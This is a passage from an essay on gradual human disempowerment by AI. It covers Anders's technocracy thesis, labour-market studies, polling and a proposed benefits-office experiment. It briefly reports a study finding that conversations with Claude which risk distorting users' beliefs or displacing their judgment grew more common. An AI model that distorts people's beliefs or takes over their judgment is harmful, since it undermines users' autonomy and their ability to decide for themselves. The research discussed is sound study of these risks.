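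Anders's reaction to the Vietnam War supports both readings. He campaigned against the war although he thought the chances of success were slight, which a fatalist would hardly have done. When North Vietnam won, he admitted in a footnote that this contradicted his conviction that technocracy had already triumphed. He then explained this away by saying that the United States had kept its supremacy while the victors had still not recovered. It is hard to think of an event that would count against his theory if the defeat of the world's most technically advanced army doesn't.

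### Whether it is happening, and whether people mind

Nobody has a good overall measure of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws become, but they admit that there is often no outside standard to compare with.

Early evidence about AI's effect on work is mixed. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours. AI has improved a great deal since both studies, and neither measured influence, which people can lose while keeping their jobs.

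The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closer. They found that conversations which risked distorting users' beliefs or displacing their judgment became more common over time. They could not determine why, and people may simply have begun to bring Claude more personal problems. Users rated these conversations highly, which suggests that many did not mind at the time.

When researchers ask about AI in general, many people say they are concerned. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. More than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The Fields medallists and the worried employees of AI companies also spoke up. All this is evidence against the idea that the public notices nothing. But the same person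 can tell a pollster that she is worried and hand another task to a chatbot that afternoon, because her worry is about society and the chatbot saves her an hour. Incentives explain this well enough, but it is harder to say whether people would take decisions back if they lost nothing by doing so.

### What psychology would have to explain

Researchers could try to find out with sixty benefits offices like the one above. The government would guarantee half of them enough money and staff to return decisions to people, with no penalty for being slower. In half the offices in each group, caseworkers and councillors would spend a day reviewing what had changed. They would compare how one claimant's case would have gone eight years earlier with how it went now, and read a list of every decision that people no longer made. Everyone would say beforehand which decisions they thought people should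 make.

If the offices with guaranteed money took those decisions back whether or not they had spent the day, incentives alone would explain this and Anders would add nothing. If they did so only after the day, a failure to picture the loss had probably been holding them back, as he would predict. If they still left the decisions to the system, they might be relieved to be rid of them, or they might have concluded that it decides better. To tell which, the researchers would have to include some decisions that people demonstrably make better than the system does. Incentives would not easily explain an office that had the money, had seen the loss and still left those decisions to the system.
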